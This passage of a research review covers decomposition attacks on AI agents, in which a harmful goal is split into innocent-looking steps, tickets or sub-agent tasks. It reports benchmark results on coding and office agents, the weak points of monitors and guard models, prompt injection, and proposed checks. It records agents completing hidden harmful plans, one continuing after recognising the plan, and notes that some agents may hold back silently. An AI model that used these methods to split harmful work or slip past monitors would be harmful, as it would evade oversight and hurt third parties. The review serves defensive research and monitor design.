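| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

Qwen3-Coder completed 15.7% of the whole tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 2.8%, and the other five agents completed none. Fewer refusals don't explain all of the rise in success when tasks were split, because the whole tasks were also hard. GPT-5-mini attempted about 12% of them and completed none. Qwen3-Coder, which refused relatively few, completed about a fifth of the whole tasks it attempted and a third of the split ones, so splitting also helped with the work itself. DecompBench has no harmless tasks in both whole and split form, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from hiding the plan.

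Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusal behavior removed. It never refused, but it completed none of them, so the tasks require a stronger agent.

### When the agent has the whole conversation

An agent in a fresh session may miss the plan because it can't see the earlier steps. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept all the steps in one conversation, so the agent could see them. They collected 365 harmful tasks, mostly from earlier benchmarks, for agents that work with files, a browser, a database, a note-taking app or a command line. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to spread each task over several turns, usually three or four.

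Success rose by 16 points on average across six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest rise, from about 45% to 72%. DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest, 8.8 points, but it ended with the highest rate, 88.6%, so its small rise does not indicate safety. GPT-5.2's rate rose 14.2 points to 51%.

Only 30.4% of the tasks behind these results involve decomposition, where the harm emerges from steps that look acceptable individually. In the other 69.6%, the deceiver hides an intact harmful instruction behind a harmless name or inside a file, then gets the agent to act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was vulnerable to both, at 69.4% for the split tasks and 73.2% for the hidden ones.

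Conversation length also seems to matter. Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 70 tasks and found that the attack succeeded more often when the harmful task was split into more steps. Inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the original steps also raised the success rate, but by less. These tasks only put more text between the pieces of evidence, without giving the agent any new reason to trust the user.

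DecomposedHarm, a 2025 collection, shows a similar effect. Its creators found that mixing random harmless requests into a sequence made the plan harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues describe the collection as harmful tasks adapted from AgentHarm and split into steps that people have checked, with 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences for agents. Each harmful sequence has three to thirteen requests, with a label on the request where the goal becomes achievable. Most of these benchmarks lack harmless split sequences like the ones in DecomposedHarm. However, it contains only the user's side of each conversation, so it records no agent's behaviour, and it has mainly been used to test monitors.

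Fixed scripts also can't react to the agent's replies, as a real deceiver can. *Helpful to a Fault* describes an automated attacker that adopts a harmless persona, works through an illicit plan step by step and adapts its follow-ups to the agent's replies. On AgentHarm scenarios, it got agents to complete substantially more than single prompts did. The operator in the bulk-mail case was more like this attacker than like a script, because he kept changing his story until the agent dropped its objection.

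Li and colleagues also have some evidence that agents could notice more than they do. Before deployment, they had an agent study each of its tools, invent harmful uses, try them in a sandbox and write down what it learned. With these notes in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 22% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 72% without them. They did not retrain the model, so it already had much of the ability it needed. The other models improved less, and the smallest reduction was 18.6 points.

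The notes didn't make Claude refuse any of 170 ordinary tasks. This is a weak check, because ordinary tasks are much easier to tell from attacks than a family's house move is from a burglary. Li and colleagues also had a model write harmless but borderline tasks, and report no false refusals on those either.

### Harmless tickets that add up to vulnerable code

Programmers often receive work as tickets, short requests to add a feature or fix a bug. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a deceiver, perhaps a malicious employee, who writes tickets to get a security hole into the finished software. The coding agent gets three ordinary-looking tickets, one at a time. The code is secure after one or two of them but open to attack after all three.

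Steinberg and Gal made 199 of these sequences for ten web applications. To score an agent, they ran its finished code and attacked it, which gives firmer evidence than another model's opinion. They repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand, and all 100 were real.

Nine coding agents produced exploitable code in between 53.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 85.9% (GPT-5.3) of the sequences, and refused only twice in all the runs. Each ticket went to a fresh session, but the agent had access to the code from earlier tickets, so it had much more evidence of the plan than an agent that starts each step with nothing.

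Steinberg and Gal then described the complete change to four of the agents in a single request. The rate of vulnerable code fell to between 0% and 20.4%. The two Claude models refused 78% to 89% of the time. The two OpenAI models more often accepted the job and wrote a secure version.

The single request describes how the finished code should behave, which the three tickets never mention, so the two versions differ in more than length. Steinberg and Gal say they worded the request as an ordinary ticket, but one of the refusals they quote was on the grounds that it "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of withholding the goal and splitting the work.

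Steinberg and Gal came closer to isolating the effect of the split by letting the agents remember earlier tickets. The attack's success rate fell by 22.6 points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, and hardly at all for the Gemini and Kimi agents. They conclude that memory closes about half of the gap between tickets and direct requests, but their figures for those four agents suggest less. GPT-5.3's gap was 65.5 points, so memory closed about a third of it, and for GPT-5.4 it closed about 4%. Either way, most of the agents' failures can't be due to forgetting.

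Some of them may not be due to deception either. Coding agents also write insecure code for honest employers, and MOSAIC-Bench has no innocent ticket sequences to show how often these agents would leave a similar vulnerability when nobody had planned one. Steinberg and Gal also selected the sequences from about 400 candidates, keeping only those where the attack worked reliably on a model solution and the tickets looked natural. They warn against treating the rates as estimates for arbitrary tickets.

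### Results on newer models

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol are the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in these experiments, though both already have successors. In DecompBench, they refused split tasks about two to three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and they completed fewer of them. Refusals explain only part of the lower completion rate. Opus 5's success rate was 25 points below Haiku's, with about 8 of those points due to extra refusals and the other 17 to tasks it failed without refusing. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the two newer models only once per task. After reading the traces, they attributed these models' lower success rates to overthinking. If they are right, a later model that thinks more efficiently could be easier to misuse.

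GPT-5.6-sol's results show that performance on one test can be a poor guide to performance on another. In Isak and Dressman's tests, the model produced no login page or phishing email for the attacker, who also earned no credit in the incendiary scenario, yet it completed 48.2% of DecompBench's split tasks. This may be partly because safety training commonly covers phishing and weapons, whereas a step in DecompBench usually looks like routine office work with files and databases. Copilot's filters may also account for some of the difference.

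Developers describe their tests of new models, and the results, in documents called system cards. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also reports that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. Both system cards also cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents.

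A multi-turn test measures resistance to splitting a harmful task across turns only if each turn looks harmless on its own. If the conversation makes the harmful subject obvious, a model can score well without inferring a plan. So stable multi-turn scores don't contradict Opus 5's results on DecompBench.

### Noticing and refusing

All these experiments record what an agent did, not whether it recognised the plan. An agent can recognise the plan and still carry it out, or refuse for some other reason without recognising it.

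An agent can refuse a step that looks harmful without recognising the plan behind it. DecompBench probably contains many such refusals. The guard models that checked each step in isolation flagged about 3% of the steps. If flagged steps were distributed at random among six-step tasks, about 17% of the tasks would contain at least one ($1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17$). The agents refused between 1.8% and 16.6% of the split tasks, so occasional suspicious steps could account for all of these refusals. The agents also had little chance to recognise the larger plan, because the conversation restarted for each step.

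An agent can also avoid the harm without refusing. The OpenAI models that wrote secure code in Steinberg and Gal's single-request test may have recognised a dangerous design and corrected it without suspecting anyone of malice. For a coding agent, this is arguably better than refusing, since an honest employer gets working software. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a post discouraging self-harm when asked to encourage it.

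Researchers can easily misread this kind of behaviour as incompetence. Isak and Dressman's grader attributed every failure that wasn't a clear refusal to lost context. Kothamasu and colleagues likewise count any failure without an explicit refusal as a failure of skill, even when the agent carried out the harmful action but described it in a way that revealed its purpose. Revealing the purpose could be clumsiness or a kind of honesty. Li and colleagues looked more closely at the tasks their agents had neither refused nor completed, and found that technical errors explained 74%. In some of the remaining tasks, the agents may have held back without saying so.

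Compliance is just as ambiguous, because an agent may have had nothing to notice in a fresh session, or may have recognised the plan from the full conversation and carried on anyway, as Claude did in some of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Asking the model afterwards, as Uppaal and colleagues did, gives only indirect evidence of which explanation is correct.

MOSAIC-Bench shows that asking a model to review code can greatly affect whether it notices a problem. When Steinberg and Gal gave Claude Opus 4.6 the combined code changes and told it to review them as a senior engineer would, it approved only 18.1% of the vulnerable ones. It approved 8.5% when it also had access to the rest of the code. But when the same model worked through the tickets as a programmer, it produced exploitable code in more than half of the sequences. Some of the gap must come from the reviewer seeing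 all the finished changes together. However, Opus 4.6 still produced exploitable code in about 43% of the sequences when it could remember every ticket, so it seems that an agent with a job to finish often doesn't look for problems it could find.

A cleaner test of recognition would hold one step fixed and vary what came before it. If an agent books a locksmith when that is the only request, but objects when the same user has just asked when the house will be empty, the earlier request must have made the difference. The researcher would still have to test the same pair of requests coming from the family who lives there, because the agent may object to those too.

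## Helping the agent check what it is told

An agent that objects to the burglar's requests may also object to the family's, so it needs a way to tell the two apart. It can do this partly from within the task, using the requests themselves, the files and accounts its tools can reach, and the user's answers to questions. Suppose the removals firm's assistant has every request in one conversation, along with the user's claim to be moving house.

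### Five checks, in order

The agent can begin by listing what it has already found or arranged, adding the next step, and asking what someone with all of it could do. For example, someone with an unoccupied house, a locksmith and a van could clear the house out. That person could be a burglar or the owner, so this check only produces a list of possible purposes.

The best time for the agent to check what it has been told is just before an action that is hard to undo. The agent can withdraw a furniture advert in seconds, but it can't undo a locksmith opening the door. Making the check a separate job also seems to help. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most of the vulnerable code it saw as a reviewer, but often wrote such code as a programmer.

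The agent can also compare the stated purpose with what it sees. If the user is moving, the address given to the locksmith should match the one on the removals contract, and the van should have a destination. The purpose also limits what the user should need to know. Someone moving out, for example, doesn't need the neighbours' holiday dates. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as an account still registered at a parent's address. But the agent should check any explanation the user offers, and the agent in the bulk-mail case went wrong by accepting one without checking it.

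The third check is to sort the user's claims by whether anyone could confirm them.

| Claim | Can the agent check it? |
|---|---|
| The house is at this address | Yes, but this is true for a burglar as well |
| The user lives there | Partly, against the firm's customer records |
| The landlord has agreed to new locks | Yes, by contacting the landlord through details the user didn't supply |
| The user has lost the old keys | No |

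A burglar who uses an agent to book a van will tell the truth about much of the job, such as the address, the van size and the date. Confirming these details may make the story seem sound, but it doesn't help the agent tell a burglary from a house move. It is more useful to check the claim that would be false if the plan were harmful, which here is that the person lives in the house. Honest people often make claims that nobody can check, so an uncheckable claim isn't a sign of lying, but it does little to settle the question because a liar would make it too.

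Then the agent can look for proof of permission. Good proof names the specific target and action, and the agent can get it from someone other than the user. A bug bounty programme's web page is better proof than a copy the user pasted into the conversation. Tenancy agreements are easy to forge, so confirmation from the letting agent, reached through the phone number on its website, is stronger proof.

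If the agent is still unsure, it can ask the user a question whose answer it can check. "Are you moving house?" doesn't help, because a burglar would also say yes. "Who is arranging the key handover, and may I confirm the date with them?" is better, because most families can answer it in a few seconds, while a burglar has to refuse or name somebody who will contradict him. The agent in the denial-of-service case asked about the target but accepted the answers without checking them.

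The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, tells them to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). The agent can sometimes avoid having to ask by choosing a safer way to do the job. For example, it can book a locksmith who asks for proof of residence at the door, which would stop the burglar without preventing the family from getting new locks.

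### How weak evidence adds up

Most of what an agent notices is weak evidence, so its suspicion should grow slowly. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a burglar, so the odds of a harmful plan are 1 to 9,999 before the agent sees any evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the plan is harmful than if it is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the odds by this ratio.

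Now suppose the job has grown to seven steps, each twice as likely under a harmful plan, and that the steps are independent, so that under either plan one step doesn't make another more or less likely. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 2^7 = \frac{128}{9{,}999},$$

and the probability is $128/(128 + 9{,}999)$, or about 1.3%. Seven steps that all point the same way still leave the agent nearly 99% sure that the user is innocent.

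A single contradiction can be stronger evidence. Suppose the address for the locksmith doesn't match the customer's contract, and that such a mismatch is ten times as likely with a burglar as with a family. The probability that the customer is a burglar rises to about 11%. The AI agent then asks to confirm the handover with the letting agent, a check that 90% of families and 5% of burglars would pass. Passing divides the odds that the customer is a burglar by 18, and failing multiplies them by 9.5.

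| Evidence so far | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a harmful plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.01% |
| Seven independent steps | 128 | 1.3% |
| The address contradicts the contract | 10 | 11% |
| The user then passes the check | 1/18 | 0.7% |
| Or the user fails it | 9.5 | 55% |

The check is worth making because either result changes the probability a lot, provided the check is hard to cheat. If half of all burglars could pass, a pass would lower the probability only from 11% to 6.6%.

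Steps in a real plan are seldom independent. A family that has hired a van will probably want to sell some furniture and change some locks as well, because all of these come with moving. The agent then has to use the ratio for each step given the steps before it:

$$\text{total ratio} = \prod_{i=1}^{7} \frac{P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}, \text{harmful})}{P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}, \text{innocent})}$$

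If the first step shows that somebody is emptying a house, and the other six are then equally common among burglars and families, each later ratio is 1. The total ratio is only 2, and the probability is 0.02%. An agent that multiplied all seven ratios as if the steps were independent would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 63.

Dependence can also make a combination much more suspicious than its parts. Many people look up when another household will be away, perhaps to plan a visit, and many people book locksmiths, but few do both for the same address. Suppose 10% of innocent users make each request but only 0.1% make both, while 20% of burglars make both and no burglar makes only one. Each request is still just twice as likely to come from a burglar, but the two together are 200 times as likely. That raises the probability that the user is a burglar to about 2%, which is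 higher than it was after seven independent steps. The first check covers the steps together because an agent that scored each step separately and multiplied the scores would miss this dependence.

All these numbers are invented, and the starting odds affect the result most. If one user in 100 were a burglar, seven independent steps would raise the chance that this user is a burglar to 56%. An agent can't learn the starting odds from one conversation, though a developer that studies misuse across its whole service may have some idea of them.

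### What developers tell their models about unverified claims

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they train their models to follow. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. For the seven independent steps, that group contains about 78 families for every burglar.

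Imagining everyone who might send a message suits a model that answers the same message many times, since each answer is in effect a policy. The exercise addresses uncertainty about the sender, but it can't make up for missing steps, because the senders Claude imagines depend on how much of the plan it can see. If it gets only the locksmith booking, in a fresh session, it will imagine everyone who books a locksmith and rightly decide to help.

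The constitution also gives stated reasons some weight even though Claude can't confirm them. Under Bayes' rule, a reason deserves weight only if honest users give it more often than liars do, and a liar will choose the reason that works best. A reason might count slightly against the user if honest people rarely explain themselves. The argument for giving reasons weight anyway is that a nurse asking about doses or a tester asking about a server can seldom prove who they are in a chat window, and Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

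The constitution favours good judgement over strict rules in most cases, but acknowledges that rules make a model harder to manipulate. A cover story can mislead an agent that relies on judgement, because judgement responds to context. A rule against attacking any system without written authorisation would apply whatever the user said. The constitution keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be severe or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Requests that might serve an ordinary burglary or a bulk mailing would presumably still be left to judgement.

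The constitution treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one whose lockpicking student does. An agent is closer to the first locksmith than a chatbot is, because it may run a password attack that a chatbot would only explain. An agent should therefore arguably have better evidence of permission before running the attack than a chatbot needs before explaining it.

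Claude is also told that it isn't the only safeguard, which gives it some room to help in doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly lists the model's own alignment alongside sandboxing, systems that block requests, and monitoring. Relying on other safeguards is reasonable when they exist, but the agent often can't tell whether they do. A deployer running a downloaded model on its own server may have none of them. Each party may also skip a check because it expects another to do it, as when the assistant books the locksmith assuming he will ask for identification, and he assumes the app already has.

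OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend.

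The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found the new version similar in practice to the old one. By his account, under the new version GPT should consider other evidence of what the user wants, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. The pages on context are mostly about using a person's history to serve them better without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. An agent could use the same history to notice a harmful plan, though that doesn't seem to be the main purpose of those pages.

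Under another rule, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when someone describes the task as a simulation or an evaluation, or when it shows signs of being one. This is directly relevant to cover stories because deceivers often say that the work is only a test, like the operator who told an agent that live surveillance cameras were part of a competition. But the rule doesn't apply when GPT has explicit instructions otherwise, and a deceiver can give such instructions. Mowshowitz also objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. His objection would matter in the camera case, where getting into the cameras was the task itself.

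He also complains more broadly that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the examples will help least with deceivers' requests, which are hard cases by design. In addition, OpenAI says that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

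### Giving the agent more context

A running record of earlier subtasks is a simple way to help an agent that starts each step afresh. After each step, the agent notes what the user said they wanted, what it suspects they want, and a risk score, and it reads the note before the next step. In one informal experiment with ten harmful chains of three steps, a record like this improved GPT-4o's refusals by 10%, probably one chain. With the record, GPT-5.2 refused earlier in 20% of cases, probably two chains, though it would have refused those chains anyway. The record caused no extra refusals on ten harmless chains. The harmful steps came from prompts written as attacks in their own right, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how a record would help when the steps look innocent.

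The larger MOSAIC-Bench tests are less encouraging, since memory of earlier tickets helped some coding agents but made little difference to others.

A record can also do damage. If the agent wrongly guesses at the second step that a family is planning a burglary, that guess stays in the record for the rest of the move. A deceiver who controls the computer can delete the record or write his own, like the fraudster who stored a blanket approval in his agent's memory. Even the record of a single conversation isn't always complete. The 2025 Model Spec said that ChatGPT may shorten the history of a very long conversation, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts. An early step might therefore be gone when the agent needs it.

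Prompting an agent to think about misuse has worked better than just giving it more history. Li and colleagues' notes on harmful uses of tools made a much larger difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than memory made to any agent in MOSAIC-Bench. A deployer may get some of the same benefit by writing an explicit check into the agent's instructions.

Training might build in this habit, so deployers wouldn't have to ask for it. The developers' documents set out aims but don't measure results, so it is hard to say how far they have achieved this. A fair test would train the same model with and without the guidance, then give both versions split tasks and matched controls.

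### Why sub-agents see least

Many services now divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator agent receives the user's request, writes a plan and sends each part to a sub-agent, which may get only its own instructions. The sub-agent that books the locksmith isn't told about the van and never talks to the person who wants the door open. It can't perform the first check, and it may have no way to ask a question.

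A deceiver may not have to split the plan himself, because the orchestrator does it for him. In one scenario from *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), an employee sends a single routine-sounding request for customer account data to be synced continuously to an outside reporting service, so that the board can see it on personal devices. The orchestrator assigns one sub-agent to extract the records, another to reformat them and a third to publish them. Each part is ordinary office work, but together they send personal data outside the company without the approval its policy requires.

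The orchestrator produced plans that broke policy in 10 of 14 such scenarios (71%). Classifiers from six families flagged none of the individual subtasks. With a weaker orchestrator the rate fell to 36%, which suggests that better planning makes the problem worse, though this is one comparison on very few scenarios.

Ahad and colleagues propose checking the whole plan before any sub-agent starts. A second model reads the plan and must name any policy clause the plan breaks. This requirement seems to reduce false alarms. A simpler rubric, run on another model, flagged 36% of plans that complied with policy, and the clause-naming judge cleared all of those. Together with fixed rules about where data may flow, the judge caught all ten attacks and flagged none of the eight harmless controls.

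The perfect detection score is partly circular, because an attack counted as confirmed only if the same judge had flagged the plan. The eight harmless controls are also weak evidence, since a judge that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still clear all eight about 6% of the time. The researchers wrote the controls while a model wrote the attacks, so the two sets may also differ in style.

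The idea is still sound for a company with written policies. Publishing that data without approval breaks the policy even if an honest manager asks for it, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the employee is malicious. The burglary is harder to detect this way because no policy forbids hiring a van and a locksmith in the same week.

An obvious remedy is to state the purpose of each task when delegating it. The locksmith sub-agent would then be told that a customer is moving out of a particular house, and could notice that the booking is for a different one. A sub-agent asked to rank the contents of a database for intelligence value could see that this isn't part of a security test. Stating the purpose also helps honest users, because the sub-agent doesn't have to guess why they want an odd-looking task done.

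But if the stated purpose is false, passing it down misleads the sub-agent too. The sub-agent gets an innocent reason for a step it might otherwise have questioned, and Mai and colleagues found that models give more help when a request comes with such a reason. Checking each step against the user's stated goal doesn't solve this. AlignmentCheck, a tool that runs this check, flagged none of the subtasks in Ahad and colleagues' scenarios, because they all served the goal as the user had worded it.

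The claim may also seem more credible after the orchestrator passes it on. A user says that the landlord has agreed to new locks, the orchestrator writes "the landlord has agreed" into the sub-agent's instructions, and the sub-agent reads it as a fact from the removals firm. It would be safer for the orchestrator to pass on each claim with its source, whether that is the user, the firm's records or the orchestrator's own inference. The sub-agent would then know which claims it could rely on. It would also need a way to report conflicts to the orchestrator, which could compare them with reports from the other sub-agents.

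The new Model Spec forbids GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating the work. That should stop an orchestrator from giving a sub-agent a job that the orchestrator knows it should refuse, but an orchestrator that believes the cover story would delegate the job in good faith. In the GTG-1002 and Hephaestus operations, the deceivers ran the software that assigned the tasks, so they could control what each agent learned about the rest of the work.

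## Monitoring a single conversation

The sub-agent that books the locksmith may never see any mention of the van, but a monitor can read about both if the deployer gives it access. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the orchestrator's trace because it contains every request sent to the sub-agents. A monitor also doesn't have to complete the user's task, which may help it notice problems that an agent working on the task misses.

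### What a monitor sees, when it judges and what it scores

Whoever builds a monitor has to choose what part of the trace it sees, how often it judges, and what it scores.

Suppose the removals firm's assistant has just said it will book a locksmith. A monitor that sees only this message has almost no evidence about whether the booking is part of a harmful plan. If it also sees that the user asked when the house would be empty, it can score the content of the conversation (how harmful the requests are taken together) or the agent's action (how harmful it is to book this locksmith now, given everything that came before). The two scores differ most when a conversation contains harmful text that the agent doesn't act on.

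A monitor can raise a flag only when it evaluates the conversation, so one that reads the trace after the session can report harm done during the session but can't prevent it. Evaluating at every message is safer but takes more computation, because a monitor that uses the history has to reread it each time. In a conversation of 72 equally long messages, that means reading 2,628 messages instead of 72, although storing already processed text can avoid some of this work.

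Pramod and colleagues compared 17 configurations. Fourteen prompt an ordinary language model for a score, and the other three use guard models. The researchers put every score on a scale from 1 to 10. The monitor flags the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

Model size and lengthy reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected decomposition attacks. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 reached an AUC of 0.94 when it scored the whole conversation, compared with 0.96 for the 27-billion-parameter version. When Qwen3.6 reasoned step by step before scoring, it produced 38 to 113 times as much text and its AUC fell slightly.

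### The harm window

Recall counts a flag as a success wherever it falls, even on a harmless opening question or after the stolen data has gone. Pramod and colleagues therefore also ask whether the first flag falls within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the overall goal:

$$W = [E,\; O_{\text{exec}}]$$

$E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. $O$ is the first message in which it commits to the deceiver's overall goal, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call at or after $O$. If the agent never makes such a call, the window ends at $O$.

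The example is a phishing attack, in which a false message tricks a company's employees into giving up their passwords. The trace has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Begins searching public information | Early |
| 14 | Drafts the phishing message | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it ($E$) | In the window |
| 32 | Sends it | In the window |
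| 41–44 | Collects the passwords | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to sending the deceiver the stolen data ($O$) | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

This window is 44 messages long, but the median window for decomposition attacks is 10. A flag at message 67 gets the same credit as one at message 25, even though the agent has already stolen the passwords by message 67. The measure therefore shows whether the monitor reacted before the final step, but is less informative about how much damage the monitor prevented.

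Message 14 is debatable. The labelling rules treat drafting as preparation because an unsent draft does no harm. Claude Opus 5 applied these rules without seeing the deceiver's stated goal or the existing label for $O$. A model from another developer relabelled 40 of the traces and chose the same message in 27 of them. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, so the start of the window is partly a matter of judgement.

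### High recall, poor timing

The benchmark contains about 6,200 traces. Pramod and colleagues built 1,165 of them from DecomposedHarm's sequences of requests, about half of them harmful, and made 582 more by mixing harmless requests into the harmful sequences. In another 1,644, the agent refuses partway through, and 2,828 involve prompt injection. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools for the decomposition traces. It also completed the prompt-injection traces, which start from recorded runs of other agents.

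With Gemma 4 as the monitor too, the main designs gave these results on decomposition attacks:

| What the monitor scores | AUC | Recall | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| The agent's current action, given the history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
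| Quotations that another call picks out of the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

The recall and best-threshold figures are the highest each monitor reached while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations, and they can come from different thresholds. A stricter threshold misses more attacks and can delay the first flag until after the agent has done something harmful.

A monitor that scores the purpose of the whole conversation catches nearly every attack, but its first flag falls in the harm window on only 16.6% of harmful traces. Scoring the agent's current action raises this to 43.3%. The monitor that scores quotations has the highest rate, 49.5%.

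These timing figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold using the same conversations they tested on, whereas a deployer has to choose one beforehand. For the last column, they set the threshold on a small sample of harmless conversations, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 500 random samples. The action monitor then did worse than the monitor that sees only the latest message. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the action monitor did slightly better in a single test of this kind, at 39.5% to 36.4%. The advantage of scoring actions is therefore less certain than the best-threshold results suggest.

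When the limit was 2% instead of 10%, five of the six combinations tested on Gemma (three core designs, two kinds of attack) had no usable threshold. If a monitor gives some harmless conversations the maximum score, it will flag them at even the strictest threshold.

The latest message alone gives a high AUC of 0.90, but many of these traces contain steps that are openly harmful on their own, such as sending the phishing message. Plans like the burglary, in which every step is ordinary, would probably be harder for all of these monitors.

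### Why the flags come early

In one test with a threshold set in advance, the monitor that scored the purpose of the whole conversation flagged 88.8% of harmful traces too early and 1.1% too late. It never flagged 6.3%.

Many of the early flags came one message before the window. The window opens with a message from the agent, but this monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request that the agent is about to accept. In the phishing trace, that would be message 24. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, almost the same as for the action monitor. On decomposition attacks, most of the apparent advantage of scoring actions is therefore a difference of one message. A deployer would lose nothing by getting the flag one message sooner.

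Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message early, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message or researching a private individual. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a mistake. Also counting flags up to four messages before the window raises the action monitor's share to 57.7% and the quotation monitor's to 63.3%.

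So an early flag often means that the monitor has detected something real. Whether the flag justifies stopping the agent depends on how many honest people prepare in the same way.

### Conversations that end in a refusal

Pramod and colleagues tested this further with "refusal twins". Each twin copies a harmful trace up to a certain point, where the agent instead refuses to continue. In the strictest version, the agent refuses just when it would have made its first harmful commitment, so it never does anything harmful.

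Monitors that scored actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these twins on most models. They gave the refusal itself a low score, so these flags came from the preparation before it. Monitors that scored the conversation's purpose flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models that had a usable threshold. With this scoring, most models also gave the refusal message an average of at least 8 out of 10. If the agent declines because the requests look like fraud, its refusal counts as further evidence of a malicious purpose.

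Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives, because the agent was about to stop anyway and reviewers have limited time. That is reasonable if the monitor is meant to block harmful actions. But the user in every twin did have a harmful plan, and a developer trying to find deceivers would want to know that its agent had just refused one, so that it could investigate the account. In the bulk-mail case, the agent's early objection was the best evidence in the trace.

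### Why scoring content fails on prompt injection

A monitor that scores the conversation's purpose does barely better than chance on prompt injection, while the action monitor reaches an AUC of 0.985. In 94.9% of harmful traces, the action monitor's first flag falls within the window.

Every prompt-injection trace in the benchmark contains the attacker's instruction. In the harmless traces, the agent reads the instruction, ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that scores the text therefore finds the same malicious instruction in both harmful and harmless traces. Gemma gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless traces, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate below 63%.

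A more controlled comparison used another pair of prompts. The first showed the monitor only the user's messages and the tool results, and asked whether they were malicious. The second also included the agent's messages and asked about the agent's latest action. These changes raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.85 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 on Qwen3.6.

The poor result depends partly on what counts as harmless. A deployer who wanted to know about every attempted injection would want a flag even when the agent ignored it. For stopping harm, though, scoring the action is the better general choice. It lowers Gemma's AUC on decomposition attacks by only 0.008, and the same monitor also works when the harmful instruction comes from a web page instead of the user.

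Guard models had a milder form of the same problem. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposition attacks and 0.80 on injection. Guard models sort text into categories of harmful content, none of which describes an agent obeying an instruction its user never gave.

### Do synthetic traces make monitors look too good?

A benchmark of fixed conversations written by one model, Gemma, could easily overstate how well the monitors perform. Gemma may leave traces of its own style that a monitor can pick up, and a deceiver in a recorded conversation can't change tactics after being flagged. Pramod and colleagues themselves say that benchmark results probably overestimate real safety.

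The most worrying design choice was to show Gemma the deceiver's real goal while it wrote the agent's messages. This was meant to help Gemma interpret ambiguous requests correctly, but it sometimes began working towards the goal before the user had asked. The supposedly unwitting agent might therefore reveal the plan.

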